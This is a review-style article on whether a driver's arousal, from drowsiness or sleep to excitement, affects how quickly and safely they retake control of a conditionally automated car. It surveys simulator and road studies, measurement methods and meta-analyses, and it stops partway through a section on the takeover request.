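# Driver arousal and takeover performance in conditionally automated vehicles: does higher arousal restore control faster?

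## Takeovers, arousal and how both are measured

A conditionally automated car does all the driving on certain roads and in certain conditions, while the person behind the wheel may read, watch a film or play a game. When the car comes to something it cannot handle, it signals the person, who then has a few seconds to start driving again. Researchers call this change of control a takeover and the signal a takeover request. The driver's arousal may help explain why some takeovers go well and others badly. Arousal is how activated a person is in body and mind, from near sleep to strong excitement.

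Results are mixed on whether a wide-awake driver recovers control sooner than a drowsy one, partly because different teams have measured different things under the same names.

### What Level 3 asks of a driver

The usual scale for automated cars comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in at once if something goes wrong, with or without a warning. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road. The driver becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may attend to other things but must respond to a request to take over. According to the standard's earlier edition,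 SAE International (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but the wording is hardly more precise than that.

The levels describe the role that the design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. A Level 2 driver can therefore be as sleepy or distracted as a Level 3 driver; the difference is that Level 3 permits the distraction. This matters when interpreting the evidence because some reviews pool experiments from both levels.

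The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point where the car, if it kept its present speed and lane, would reach the hazard or could no longer cope. Seven seconds is a common choice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists experiments with budgets from 2 to 60 seconds and recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds.

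### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is typing on a tablet when a tone sounds. The driver has to notice the tone, look up, put the tablet down, get hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening on the road, choose an action and carry it out. Some of these steps overlap. In *What determines the take-over time?* (2015), Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf describe a model with two parallel strands. In the physical strand, the hands return to the wheel and the foot to the brake, which brings the driver to a state they call motor readiness. In the mental strand, the driver picks out the relevant things in the scene, uses them to update their picture of the situation and selects an action. Citing earlier studies, they give typical times of under a second for the first glance at the road, 1.5 to 1.8 seconds for the hands and about 1.5 seconds for the foot.

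Zeeb and her co-authors then tested the model on 89 drivers in a simulator. They sorted the drivers into high, medium and low risk by where they had looked while the car drove itself. In an emergency, the high-risk drivers reacted late and more often inappropriately, but all the groups got their hands and feet ready equally fast. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends much more on thinking than on movement. If they are right, arousal can do little to speed up movement, and any benefit would have to come mostly from its effect on noticing, understanding and deciding.

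Jarosch, Gold and colleagues treat arousal similarly in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. They describe sensory, motor and cognitive transitions from the other task back to driving, with arousal and motivation influencing all three rather than forming a separate step. Low arousal may slow each transition in a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour. Motivation may matter even when a driver is fully awake, for example if they are two moves from winning a game and don't want to stop.

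After first turning the wheel, the driver must still deal with the hazard and steady the car. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled two simulator experiments and found that weaving and speed took eight to ten seconds to stabilise. They also describe three studies in which another team asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully capable of driving. Drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in those studies.

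### Takeover time

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the first visible sign that the driver has physically returned to driving, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press, while others measure to the first deliberate steering or braking.

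The best-known threshold for a deliberate input comes from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). Drivers in a simulator did a visual search task while travelling at 120 km/h. As the takeover request sounded, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash in their lane, 5 or 7 seconds away. The researchers counted an input as a conscious manoeuvre once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved through 10% of its travel. Below those limits, they reasoned, a driver is only keeping the car straight or touching the brake without slowing the car noticeably. When the crash was 5 seconds away, drivers first braked after an average of 2.06 seconds and first steered after an average of 2.27 seconds.

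Other teams used different end points. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and found end points ranging from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of brake travel. Thirty of the papers timed when the driver switched the automation off, while 25 timed the first manoeuvre. These two measures can give very different times for the same takeover. If a driver switches the automation off at once but looks around for two seconds before manoeuvring, only the second measure includes the delay.

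The starting point is more settled, though not entirely. In the papers that Cao's team reviewed, timing starts at the takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also included experiments without a request, in which timing starts at an event on the road. It cites one experiment in which people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which people took 19.8 seconds because the request came with a 60-second countdown and they had no reason to hurry. The difference between those times is not evidence that the second group was sleepier.

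Takeover times cluster at the fast end, but a long tail of slow responses pulls the mean above the median, so Zhang's team had to multiply medians by 1.123 to make them comparable with means. The drowsiest drivers are presumably in that tail, and an average can hide them. Nearly all the studies in Zhang's meta-analysis also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. For reasons like these, Jarosch and colleagues warn against comparing reaction times across experiments. A difference between more and less aroused drivers within one experiment is much stronger evidence than a difference between two experiments.

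### Takeover quality

Quality means how safe and smooth the driving is after the takeover. The most common measure of the safety margin is time to collision, the time left before impact if nothing changes:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{distance to the obstacle}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second, so a takeover request with 5 seconds to collision comes 167 metres before the wreck. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes 2.06 seconds later, it travels 69 metres in that time. That leaves 98 metres and a time to collision of 98 ÷ 33.3, or about 2.9 seconds.

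Researchers usually report the lowest time to collision during the manoeuvre and treat a higher minimum as a sign of a safer takeover. The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, which is false when a car brakes hard. A driver who stops just short of an obstacle will record a very small minimum without hitting anything. The measure has no meaning when nothing blocks the lane, so some teams instead calculate the time until the car would cross the lane boundary.

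Other measures describe how the car moves. Peak acceleration shows how close the tires came to the limit of their grip. In the 5-second condition of the study by Gold's team, drivers who were asked to take over reached 6.8 m/s² on average, compared with 2.9 m/s² for people who had been driving by hand throughout. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness. The standard deviation of lane position measures how much the car wanders from side to side, and was the most frequently reported quality measure in the review by Cao and colleagues. Seven of the 71 papers in that review counted collisions. Collisions are the outcome that matters most, but they are so rare in small experiments that counting them seldom gives a conclusive result.

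A takeover can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Liang and colleagues cite an argument that drivers often secure a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which makes the takeover safer by that measure but rougher. Abrupt braking can also endanger whoever is behind. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) treats response efficiency, driving safety and user experience as separate dimensions of performance. It seems right to separate them when studying arousal too, because a driver who responds quickly may not drive well afterwards.

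### What arousal is, and what it is not

*Arousal*, an entry in the research framework of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), defines arousal as a continuum of sensitivity to stimuli from outside or inside the body. The continuum extends down through sleep to anaesthesia and coma. Takeover research covers the middle range, from drivers who are nodding off to drivers who are badly frightened.

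Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and it varies separately from arousal. Furious and elated drivers are both highly aroused, while bored and contented drivers may both have low arousal.

Cognitive load is how much of a person's working memory and attention a task takes up. It can vary separately from arousal, since someone can do hard mental arithmetic calmly or be frightened with nothing to work out. In practice the two often rise together, and *When Context Dominates* (2026) notes that a demanding task can raise heart rate and sweating, which are also standard signs of arousal.

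Drowsiness is the tendency to fall asleep. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, an exhaustion that can come from too much mental work or from long passive monitoring. They write that a person can be fatigued without being drowsy, but that fatigue tends to lower arousal, and arousal that stays low can turn into drowsiness. Designers of automated cars are most concerned with passive fatigue, the tiredness and disengagement that come from having too little to do.

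Even after these related concepts are set aside, "arousal" has more than one meaning. *Neurobiological Underpinnings of Hyperarousal in Depression* separates physiological arousal, which is a person's degree of wakefulness, from emotional arousal, which is the reaction to stirring stimuli. A researcher who leaves drivers idle for an hour is varying wakefulness, while one who makes them angry is varying both emotional arousal and valence. Both may report a result about "arousal", but there is no strong reason to expect the same result.

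The most important distinction for takeovers is between tonic and phasic arousal. Tonic arousal is the level a person sustains over minutes, before any particular event. A phasic response is the short burst of activation that a single event sets off. *Readiness for Perception and Action* (Poth, 2025) makes the same distinction for alertness, the readiness to perceive and act that arousal supports. Tonic alertness drifts over minutes to hours, while phasic alertness follows an external stimulus and lasts from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. In the laboratory, a warning within about half a second before a target makes people choose their response faster, even when the warning doesn't indicate which response is correct, but sometimes they also make more mistakes.

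A takeover request is a warning of this sort. Every driver who notices it gets some phasic boost in arousal, on top of the tonic level they reached over the previous half hour. Much of the disagreement is about how far this boost can make up for a low tonic level.

### Measuring arousal

The simplest way to measure arousal is to ask drivers about it. On the Self-Assessment Manikin, one of the scales that NIMH lists, people pick from a row of drawn figures the one that matches how calm or excited they feel. This measures felt arousal, which may differ from physiological arousal. Asking also has a practical drawback, because a question just before the takeover request may wake a dozing driver.

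Sleepiness scales measure something narrower than arousal. The best known, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, has nine steps from "extremely alert" to fighting sleep. Such scales suit studies of passive fatigue, but they can't distinguish between levels of high arousal, because a relaxed, rested driver and a panicking one could both tick "extremely alert". People are also poor judges of their own state. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) describes a three-hour drive at the end of which drivers reported that their vigilance had improved, although their heart rate and brain activity pointed to poor vigilance.

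Researchers can use bodily signals to measure arousal without asking the driver. One of these signals, electrodermal activity, is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as sweat glands become more or less active. The table gives the directions of change and the main disturbances that Lohani and colleagues report for three common signals.

| Signal | With drowsiness | With load or stress | What else disturbs it |
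|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Falls | Rises | Breathing; recording artefacts |
| Electrodermal activity | Falls | Rises, also with anxiety and with low trust in the automation | Lags behind events; some people show no response |
| Pupil diameter | Shrinks | Grows with cognitive load | Changes in light, which can swamp everything else |

A rise in any of these signals could mean that the driver is thinking hard, stressed or merely more awake, so researchers need to know what the driver was doing before they can interpret it.

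The timing of an arousal measurement also matters. Gruden and colleagues cite earlier measurements of how long the reaction to a takeover request lasts: about 10 seconds in the pupil, 20 seconds in skin conductance and almost 60 seconds in heart rate. Heart rate averaged over the minute after the request therefore mostly reflects the phasic response and gives little information about the driver's state when the request came. Tonic arousal has to be measured in the minutes before the request. Urgency can also confound the results, since *When Context Dominates* links shorter warnings to higher physiological arousal, and shorter warnings also tend to produce faster takeovers. An experiment that mixes long and short warnings can therefore find that aroused drivers respond faster even if the shorter warnings caused both the arousal and the speed.

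### The question in its parts

Takeover performance includes how well drivers regain control as well as how fast, so a finding about takeover time may not apply to time to collision or lane keeping. "Higher arousal" can mean a change from drowsy to alert or from alert to agitated, and a benefit from one change would be little evidence of a benefit from the other.

An early review from the VDA, the German car industry's association, noted that the tasks in studies up to then had all put drivers near overload, and that the worst case might instead be a driver with far too little to do. Later experiments studied such underloaded drivers and have produced evidence for three positions.

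There are three views on how a driver's arousal before a takeover request affects performance. The first is that higher arousal helps, because an alert driver notices, understands and acts sooner than one who has drifted off. The second is that prior arousal makes little difference, because the request itself rouses the driver. The third is that performance follows an inverted U and is best at a middle level of arousal, because drivers are slow when arousal is too low and rash when it is too high.

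## The case that a more alert driver takes over faster

Drivers who no longer steer, brake or watch the road have very little to do, so they get drowsy. If drowsiness slows the takeover, a car that keeps its driver awake hands control to someone who reacts sooner, and even half a second matters at motorway speed.

There is good evidence that automation makes drivers drowsy. It is less clear whether drowsiness slows their takeovers. The answer depends heavily on how drowsy they are and on what else differed between the drowsy and alert drivers in each experiment.

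### Passive fatigue

In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues use a model that separates three kinds of driver fatigue. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep or from the time of day. Active fatigue comes from overload, such as dense traffic, poor visibility or a second task. Passive fatigue comes from underload. A driver who has spent two hours in heavy spray among lorries may be as worn out as one who has sat idle for two hours, but an empty road would help the first and make the second more tired.

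In *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, attributes passive fatigue to drivers having too little to do, rather than too little to look at. If so, a scenic route would not prevent it.

*Tiredness and level 3*, a study by the German insurers' accident research body, UDV, measured how quickly this happens. Psychologists in Braunschweig put 60 people in a simulator. Half had slept for just under five hours and drove in the evening; the rest had slept for nearly eight hours and drove during the day. In each group, some people drove by hand while others sat behind an automated system with no phone and nothing else to do. Trained observers watched their faces on camera, counted yawns, slow blinks and similar signs, and rated tiredness from 0 to 8.

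Half of the well-rested people using automation were moderately tired after about 35 minutes, meaning their eyes closed for up to a second at a time. Well-rested people who drove by hand showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. Among people short of sleep, half were moderately tired after about 20 minutes with automation, compared with about 40 minutes without it.

Other teams report the same pattern. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, gave people a 50-minute automated drive without any task. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules either drove or supervised a self-driving car. Supervising made them sleepier and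 slower to react than driving did, and they fell asleep unintentionally more often. Many people carry some sleep debt, and steering may hide it until automation takes over. If so, some of what researchers call passive fatigue is ordinary lack of sleep, and a well-rested driver might suffer less from an idle hour.

### Fifteen, 25 and 50 minutes of boredom

Several teams tested whether this drowsiness slows takeovers by comparing drivers kept awake with a quiz to drivers given a dull task or no task.

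Schömig's experiment, described in a review by Jarosch and colleagues, was the shortest of these. For 15 minutes, people answered quiz questions during automated driving, sat through it without a task, or drove by hand. Drowsiness stayed low in the quiz players but rose clearly in the others. Takeover quality did not differ between the three conditions. This is weak evidence against the case for alertness because, as Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues note in *Highly automated driving*, Schömig's team could not analyse the takeovers statistically. From the raw results, the team thought that 12 seconds might be enough even for a very drowsy driver.

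Jarosch and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 56 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator. Each person took two automated rides, one with a boring task and one with a quiz, both on a tablet in the centre console. In the boring task, the tablet showed a letter that changed every 10 to 15 seconds between "P", "q", "p" and "d", and the person had to touch the screen whenever it was a "p". After 25 minutes the car issued a takeover request, either because of a crash in its lane or because a sensor had failed in a bend.

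The letter task made drivers drowsy. They rated themselves increasingly sleepy, blinked more often and for longer, and spent more of the time with their eyes closed. During the quiz, their sleepiness ratings hardly changed. Yet takeovers were similar after the two tasks. In the sensor failure, average takeover time was 2.47 seconds after the letter task and 2.31 seconds after the quiz. In the crash scenario, it was 2.65 seconds after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz, so the drowsier drivers were, if anything, faster, but the difference was not statistically significant in either scenario. Acceleration, steering and lane keeping did not differ either, and one collision followed each task.

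The team suspected that 25 minutes was too short, and in a follow-up 73 people rode for 50 minutes without interruption, each doing only one of the tasks. According to the review by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers who had done the monotonous task first looked at the road after 1.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.85 seconds for the quiz players. They first braked after 2.33 seconds, compared with 1.71 for the quiz players. Four drivers from the monotonous group and two quiz players hit the obstacle.

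A delay of 0.62 seconds sounds small. At 120 km/h, the extra distance before braking is

$$33.3 \text{ m/s} \times 0.62 \text{ s} \approx 20.7 \text{ m}$$

or between four and five car lengths. The effect on a crash is larger than that suggests. Suppose an alert driver brakes at a constant 8 m/s², about the hardest that drivers braked on average in the 25-minute crash scenario, and stops just short of the obstacle. A driver who brakes equally hard but 0.62 seconds later still has 20.7 metres of braking left to do on reaching it, and hits it at

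$$\sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 20.7} \approx 18 \text{ m/s}$$

which is about 65 km/h. This is the best single piece of evidence for the position, because the delay would decide whether some drivers crash.

The bored drivers took 0.33 seconds longer to look at the road and another 0.29 seconds longer to brake after looking. Part of their delay therefore came from acting more slowly on what they saw, which fits the earlier finding by Zeeb's team that a takeover depends more on thinking than on movement.

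The collision count adds little evidence, because with roughly 36 people in each group, four crashes against two could easily be chance. Concluding that the danger begins between 25 and 50 minutes is also risky, because the two experiments differed in more than length. The shorter one compared two takeovers by the same driver, while the longer one assigned the two tasks to different people.

### Longer drives with the same task

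Changing only the length of the drive is a cleaner way to vary drowsiness. Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, did this with 30 people who watched a film of their choice throughout. Each person had three automated drives in a row, lasting 10 minutes, an hour and 10 minutes, each ending in a takeover. After the hour-long drive, they were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply than after a short one.

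This experiment benefits from placing the long drive between two short ones, which avoids much of the problem of practice. People usually get better at takeovers with practice, so if the long drive had always come last, practice could have hidden its effect, and if it had come first, lack of practice could have produced it. The film also helps, because drivers looked at the same sort of thing before every takeover. A film is more entertaining than letters on a tablet, but it still did not keep people alert for an hour.

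Not every study has found this. *Getting back in the loop* split 52 people between automated drives of 5, 15, 45 and 60 minutes, then gave them 8.3 seconds to take over. The researchers expected performance to worsen steadily with time, but the 15-minute drives looked safest overall, and results within each group were mixed. Performance also changed a lot between each person's first and second takeovers. With only about 13 people per group, a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

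Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, also reports that long automated drives changed the driver's state but not takeover performance. The traffic situation the driver faced did strongly affect performance.

### Drivers who have slept too little

The results after a night of poor sleep are no clearer than those after an idle hour, even though poor sleep should make the effect easier to find if an idle hour causes only mild drowsiness.

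The drivers in the UDV experiment received a takeover request when heavy rain began. Five seconds later, the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Ninety per cent of the drivers with automation had looked at the road within a second, had hands and feet in place within 3 to 4 seconds, and had switched the automation off within 6 to 7. They took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than drivers who had been steering all along. They therefore regained control well before they were fully aware of the road situation. Even so, they handled the braking car about as well as the manual drivers did. According to *Asleep at the automated wheel*, the journal version of the study, they were more likely to stay behind that car than to overtake it, which may simply have been prudent.

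The experiment can't show that tiredness caused those late glances, because it had no group of alert, idle drivers for comparison. Observers triggered the takeover once sleep-deprived drivers looked moderately tired, and well-rested drivers with automation had reached a similar state by the time of their takeover, after about an hour. The manual drivers were an imperfect substitute because they had been following the traffic the whole time. UDV compared the tired drivers with alert drivers from an earlier experiment, who were absorbed in an engaging task and took about as long.

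Goncalves, Happee and Bengler (2016), in *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, compared drowsy drivers with alert ones. They invited 15 people after lunch, with no coffee that day, and drove them along an endless straight road without traffic, trees or billboards. Each person reported their own sleepiness, and once it was high, after about 13 minutes on average, an obstacle appeared 5 seconds ahead. The alert group, another 16 people, met the same obstacle after only 3 minutes. Nobody crashed, and the alert drivers intervened after 1.81 seconds and the drowsy ones after 1.87. But the drowsy drivers swerved about twice as hard, with peak sideways acceleration averaging 5.03 m/s², compared with 2.58 m/s² in the alert group.

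The equal average takeover times in this experiment are weak evidence that drowsiness does not slow takeovers. Everyone had to watch the road throughout, which a Level 3 driver need not do, so the drowsy drivers may already have been looking at the obstacle when the tone sounded. The groups were also small. Given the spread of times in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.6 seconds to be statistically significant, and an experiment of that size would miss a delay like the one in the 50-minute quiz experiment about half the time.

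In *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer followed the same drivers as they grew sleepier. The 22 volunteers had slept for 4.3 hours on average and started at six in the morning. An observer rated their sleepiness and triggered a takeover each time they reached a new level, up to the point of falling asleep. In the simple takeover, drivers had to follow a narrowed lane through roadworks, and in the complex one they had to change lanes while another car approached.

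| Driver's state | Takeovers | Mean takeover time, simple version | Mean takeover time, complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21 | 1.92 s | 2.97 s |
| Slightly fatigued | 25 | 1.82 s | 2.11 s |
| Fatigued | 31 | 1.51 s | 1.75 s |
| Falling asleep | 6 | 2.67 s | 3.17 s |

Drivers took over faster as they got sleepier, until they began to fall asleep. The early improvement doesn't show that moderate sleepiness speeds people up, because the alert takeover always came first and drivers had practiced by the later ones. Kreuzmair and her co-authors think this practice masked whatever harm the fatigue did. The slowdown at the end is harder to dismiss, since practice should have made those takeovers the fastest. One driver who was falling asleep took 6.67 seconds just to get hands on the wheel. However, the bottom row is based on only six takeovers, and the team could not demonstrate an effect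 of fatigue statistically.

The only one of these experiments on a real road went against the claim that more alert drivers take over faster. Weinbeer and colleagues took 31 Audi employees on a German motorway in a right-hand-drive car. The participants sat on the left, behind a dummy wheel and pedals, while a driver hidden behind a curtain on the right drove the car. Relaxing music played, and nearly two thirds of the participants became extremely drowsy, with their eyes closed for four seconds or more, despite instructions not to fall asleep. Nine people had takeovers while alert, drowsy and extremely drowsy. On average, they took 1.74 seconds to put their hands on the wheel when alert and 1.49 seconds in each of the other two states.

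So extremely drowsy people can still respond quickly to a tone. However, they had to turn a dummy wheel to the left, a response they had practised beforehand. They had little to understand or decide, and reaching for a wheel is the part of a takeover that drowsiness should affect least. Nobody could measure how well they would have driven. The result counts against the idea that drowsy drivers fail to notice the request, but it does not rule out a delay in the thinking that comes afterwards.

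### Drivers who have just woken

Low arousal does the most obvious harm when a driver has been asleep. People who have just woken are groggy and think slowly for a while, which researchers call sleep inertia. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, say it lasts up to half an hour. Scalp electrodes show that slow brain waves typical of sleep continue after the person's eyes open.

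*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking from a nap. Seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed, and the official report named sleep inertia as the main cause. A pilot can arrange to wake up twenty minutes before resuming work, but a driver may have to take over as soon as the car reaches its limit.

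Wörle's team compared takeovers by 31 people in an alert condition with takeovers straight after sleep, which they confirmed from brain activity, and found that performance was worse after sleep. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking sleeping passengers, reports from this line of work that sleep added about 3 seconds to reaction times, about five times the delay that Jarosch's team found after 50 minutes of monotony. It also reports that people who had 15 seconds to take over drove significantly worse, while 60 seconds seemed to be enough.

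Tomzig's experiment examined depth of sleep. Twenty-four people, most of whom had slept about four hours the night before, lay back in a reclining seat and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap. An alarm then sounded, the seat moved upright, and a voice told them the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. They needed 16.4 seconds on average to take control. People who had been in medium or deep sleep made more driving errors afterwards than people who were already awake when the alarm sounded.

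Takeover times did not follow the same order. They were longest after the lightest stage of sleep, and only slightly and unreliably longer after the deeper stages. If takeovers simply slowed as arousal fell, they should have been slowest after deep sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that waking from deeper sleep was more stressful, and that stress made drivers hurry. The drivers' hearts did beat faster, by about 9.5 beats a minute in the first half-minute of driving, although their slow brain waves and their own reports pointed to low arousal. Only ten awakenings came from the lightest stage, so this order may be due to chance.

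People take much longer to take over when nobody hurries them. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), nine people took over whenever they felt ready after a nap. Over 33 drives, they took a minute and a half on average and up to about three and a half minutes. These are the times people prefer, not the fastest they can manage. The 30-second deadline in Tomzig's simulator explains more of the gap between 16 and 90 seconds than any difference in sleepiness does.

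heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, a news report on the same research institute, gives a more telling comparison. A driver who is relaxing with closed eyes but is still awake can be fully ready after about ten seconds, while a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes. To a camera these two drivers might look much the same.

Most of this work is aimed at Level 4, where the car can stay safe without the driver and sleep may be allowed. A Level 3 driver must stay awake. But the motorway passengers in Weinbeer's study were also told to stay awake, and most of them closed their eyes for seconds at a time during the drive of about two hours. Some Level 3 drivers will therefore fall asleep even if designers forbid it.

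### What the reviews add

Merlhiot and Bueno published a systematic review and meta-analysis of this literature in 2022. They kept 58 of 1,896 articles, of which 42 dealt with distraction and 17 with drowsiness. Drowsy drivers took longer to react to a takeover request, and so did distracted drivers, especially when they were holding something. Reaction time also depended on the time budget. Merlhiot and Bueno found it difficult to say how much drowsiness affected takeover quality, because too few teams had measured accelerations or collisions.

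The pooled evidence therefore favours the position on speed, which is useful because many small experiments had given no clear result. Pooling helps when individual experiments are too small to detect a half-second difference, but it doesn't correct faults that the experiments share, and Merlhiot and Bueno list several. Many studies had no proper control condition, and many gave each driver so many takeovers that people got used to them. In most studies the drivers were not very drowsy, so the average effect may understate what happens to someone who is nearly asleep. The reviewers recommend that future experiments trigger the takeover when the driver reaches a given level of drowsiness, rather than after a fixed time, and that researchers watch for brief lapses into sleep.

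Pan, Logan and colleagues updated that review in 2025 in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*. They kept its 17 articles on drowsiness and added 12 published between March 2021 and October 2024. Drowsiness again rose with the length of the automated drive, but two of their findings fit poorly with a simple link between alertness and takeover speed.

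Across the studies, doing another task during the drive made people less drowsy, but it also made them brake later and harder when they took over and come closer to a collision. Younger drivers got drowsy more easily than older ones, yet older drivers steered later and crashed more often. In both cases the more alert group was slower. Distraction and ageing have effects of their own, which can outweigh whatever alertness contributes, so these results do not show that alertness is harmful. They do show that a car could not predict from drowsiness alone who will take over well. Pan's team also complain that the existing experiments have not revealed how drowsiness affects a takeover.

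### What a quiz changes besides arousal

The finding about tasks bears on the 50-minute experiment, which is the strongest support for the position. A quiz keeps people awake, but it also gives them something to read, something to think about and perhaps a reason to finish the question before they look up. The letter task differs in all these respects, so some of the 0.62 seconds by which quiz players brake sooner may not be due to arousal.

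This could bias the result in either direction. A quiz should draw attention away from the road, which would slow the takeover and make the true benefit of alertness larger than 0.62 seconds. On the other hand, staring for 50 minutes at a screen where almost nothing happens might leave people slow to shift their attention for reasons other than sleepiness. According to the review by Jarosch and colleagues, mentally demanding tasks can either capture attention and delay the driver's understanding of the scene, or raise alertness and speed the response. In one experiment they describe, people who were on the phone braked sooner in a critical takeover than people with no task.

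One plausible reading of the quiz experiments is that a task both distracts drivers and keeps them awake. Distraction impairs takeovers from the first minute, whereas the benefit of staying awake grows as drivers without stimulation get drowsier. The two effects might roughly cancel at 25 minutes, and the benefit would outweigh the distraction at 50. That would explain why the quiz players did no better in the shorter experiment but clearly better in the longer one. Nobody has run a direct test, which would give everyone the same task and vary only how awake they were.

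The film experiment by Bourrelly and colleagues comes closest, and its result supports the position. But during an hour of automation, people not only get sleepy but also go without touching the controls and perhaps come to trust the car more. Either of the last two effects could delay a takeover even in a driver who was wide awake.

### From drowsy to awake, and no further

The larger limit is that all these experiments compare people who are bored, short of sleep or just out of bed with people who are normally awake. They therefore don't show how excitement or anger would affect a driver who is already awake.

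The evidence suggests that takeover performance does not rise in a straight line with arousal. In Kreuzmair's simulator, takeover times got worse only when drivers began to fall asleep. The Fraunhofer figures in heise online's report are about ten seconds for a resting driver and at least two minutes for a sleeping one. Merlhiot and Bueno also call for researchers to treat drowsiness as non-linear. If most of the loss happens close to sleep, most of the gain from waking a driver comes early, and a driver who is reading a novel with interest may already have nearly all of it.

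In Kreuzmair's study, the complex version added about a second to alert drivers' takeover time. That is a longer delay than 50 minutes of monotony added to braking time in the quiz experiment, so an alert driver in a difficult situation can easily be slower than a bored driver in a simple one.

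## The case that the takeover request makes prior arousal unimportant

Wide-awake drivers can be calm, sad, elated or furious, and some of these states involve much more arousal than others. According to the second of the three positions, this difference hardly matters at a takeover, because the request rouses everyone who notices it. In the main experiment behind this idea, University of Michigan researchers tested whether aroused drivers respond sooner in an automated car, as had been found in manual driving.

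### Pictures and music in manual driving

Trick, Brandigampola and Enns (2012), in *How fleeting emotions affect hazard perception and steering while driving*, had 26 students follow a car along a simulated country road with a 90 km/h limit. Photographs, some exciting and others placid, occasionally appeared on a dashboard screen, and the driver pressed a steering-wheel button to rate each one as pleasant or unpleasant. After a third of the photographs, the car ahead braked suddenly, 250 or 500 milliseconds after the button press.

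At the shorter delay, drivers braked 23 milliseconds sooner after an arousing photograph than after a calm one. The gain was 45 milliseconds for pleasant photographs and zero for unpleasant ones. At the longer delay, drivers instead braked 23 milliseconds later after arousing photographs, though this difference was only marginally significant. At 90 km/h, a car covers less than 60 centimetres in 23 milliseconds.

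In the same data, seeing any photograph at all had a bigger effect than how exciting the photograph was. Drivers braked 105 milliseconds sooner when they had just seen a photograph than when they had seen none. Trick and colleagues think the pictures alerted them. Some of the gain may also have come from anticipation, since sudden braking followed photographs often enough for drivers to expect it.

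A photograph gives a short burst of arousal, whereas music can keep arousal up for minutes, so music is closer to the tonic arousal a driver brings to a takeover. In *Driving with music* (2013), Ünal and colleagues had 47 people follow a car on a monotonous simulated road, once with music and once without. Heart rate suggested higher arousal with music, whether loud or moderate. With music, drivers also responded sooner when the lead car changed speed, and they kept their lane better.

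Navarro, Osiurak and Reynaud (2018), in *Does the Tempo of Music Impact Human Behavior Behind the Wheel?*, concluded that arousing music made drivers more responsive to the car ahead. Their experiments only partly support this. In one, music of any tempo shortened the delay before drivers matched the lead car's changes of speed, yet neither heart rate nor mood ratings showed that the music had aroused them. In another, most kinds of music made drivers feel more aroused, but the delay did not change. Drivers matched the lead car's speed more closely with music than in silence, but relaxing tracks helped as well as arousing ones. The arousing tracks also made drivers follow at a shorter distance than in silence, which Navarro's team thought cancelled any gain in safety.

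Higher arousal gave only a small and inconsistent advantage to begin with, so the takeover request had little to remove, and the Michigan result should be interpreted with that in mind.

### What the request might supply

People driving by hand divide their attention between the road and whatever else they are doing, and they must decide for themselves when to look up. An aroused driver may notice the car ahead slowing a little sooner. In a conditionally automated car, a loud, clear signal marks when the driver must take over. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance*, call this request an "attention management tool". Citing work by Zeeb's team, they argue that drivers can respond to it reflexively, so they predicted that high arousal would give little or no advantage in takeover time.

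The photograph experiment fits this argument fairly well. The appearance of any picture improved braking more than four times as much as showing an exciting picture instead of a placid one. A takeover request is a much stronger signal than a photograph on a dashboard screen, and it always requires the driver to act.

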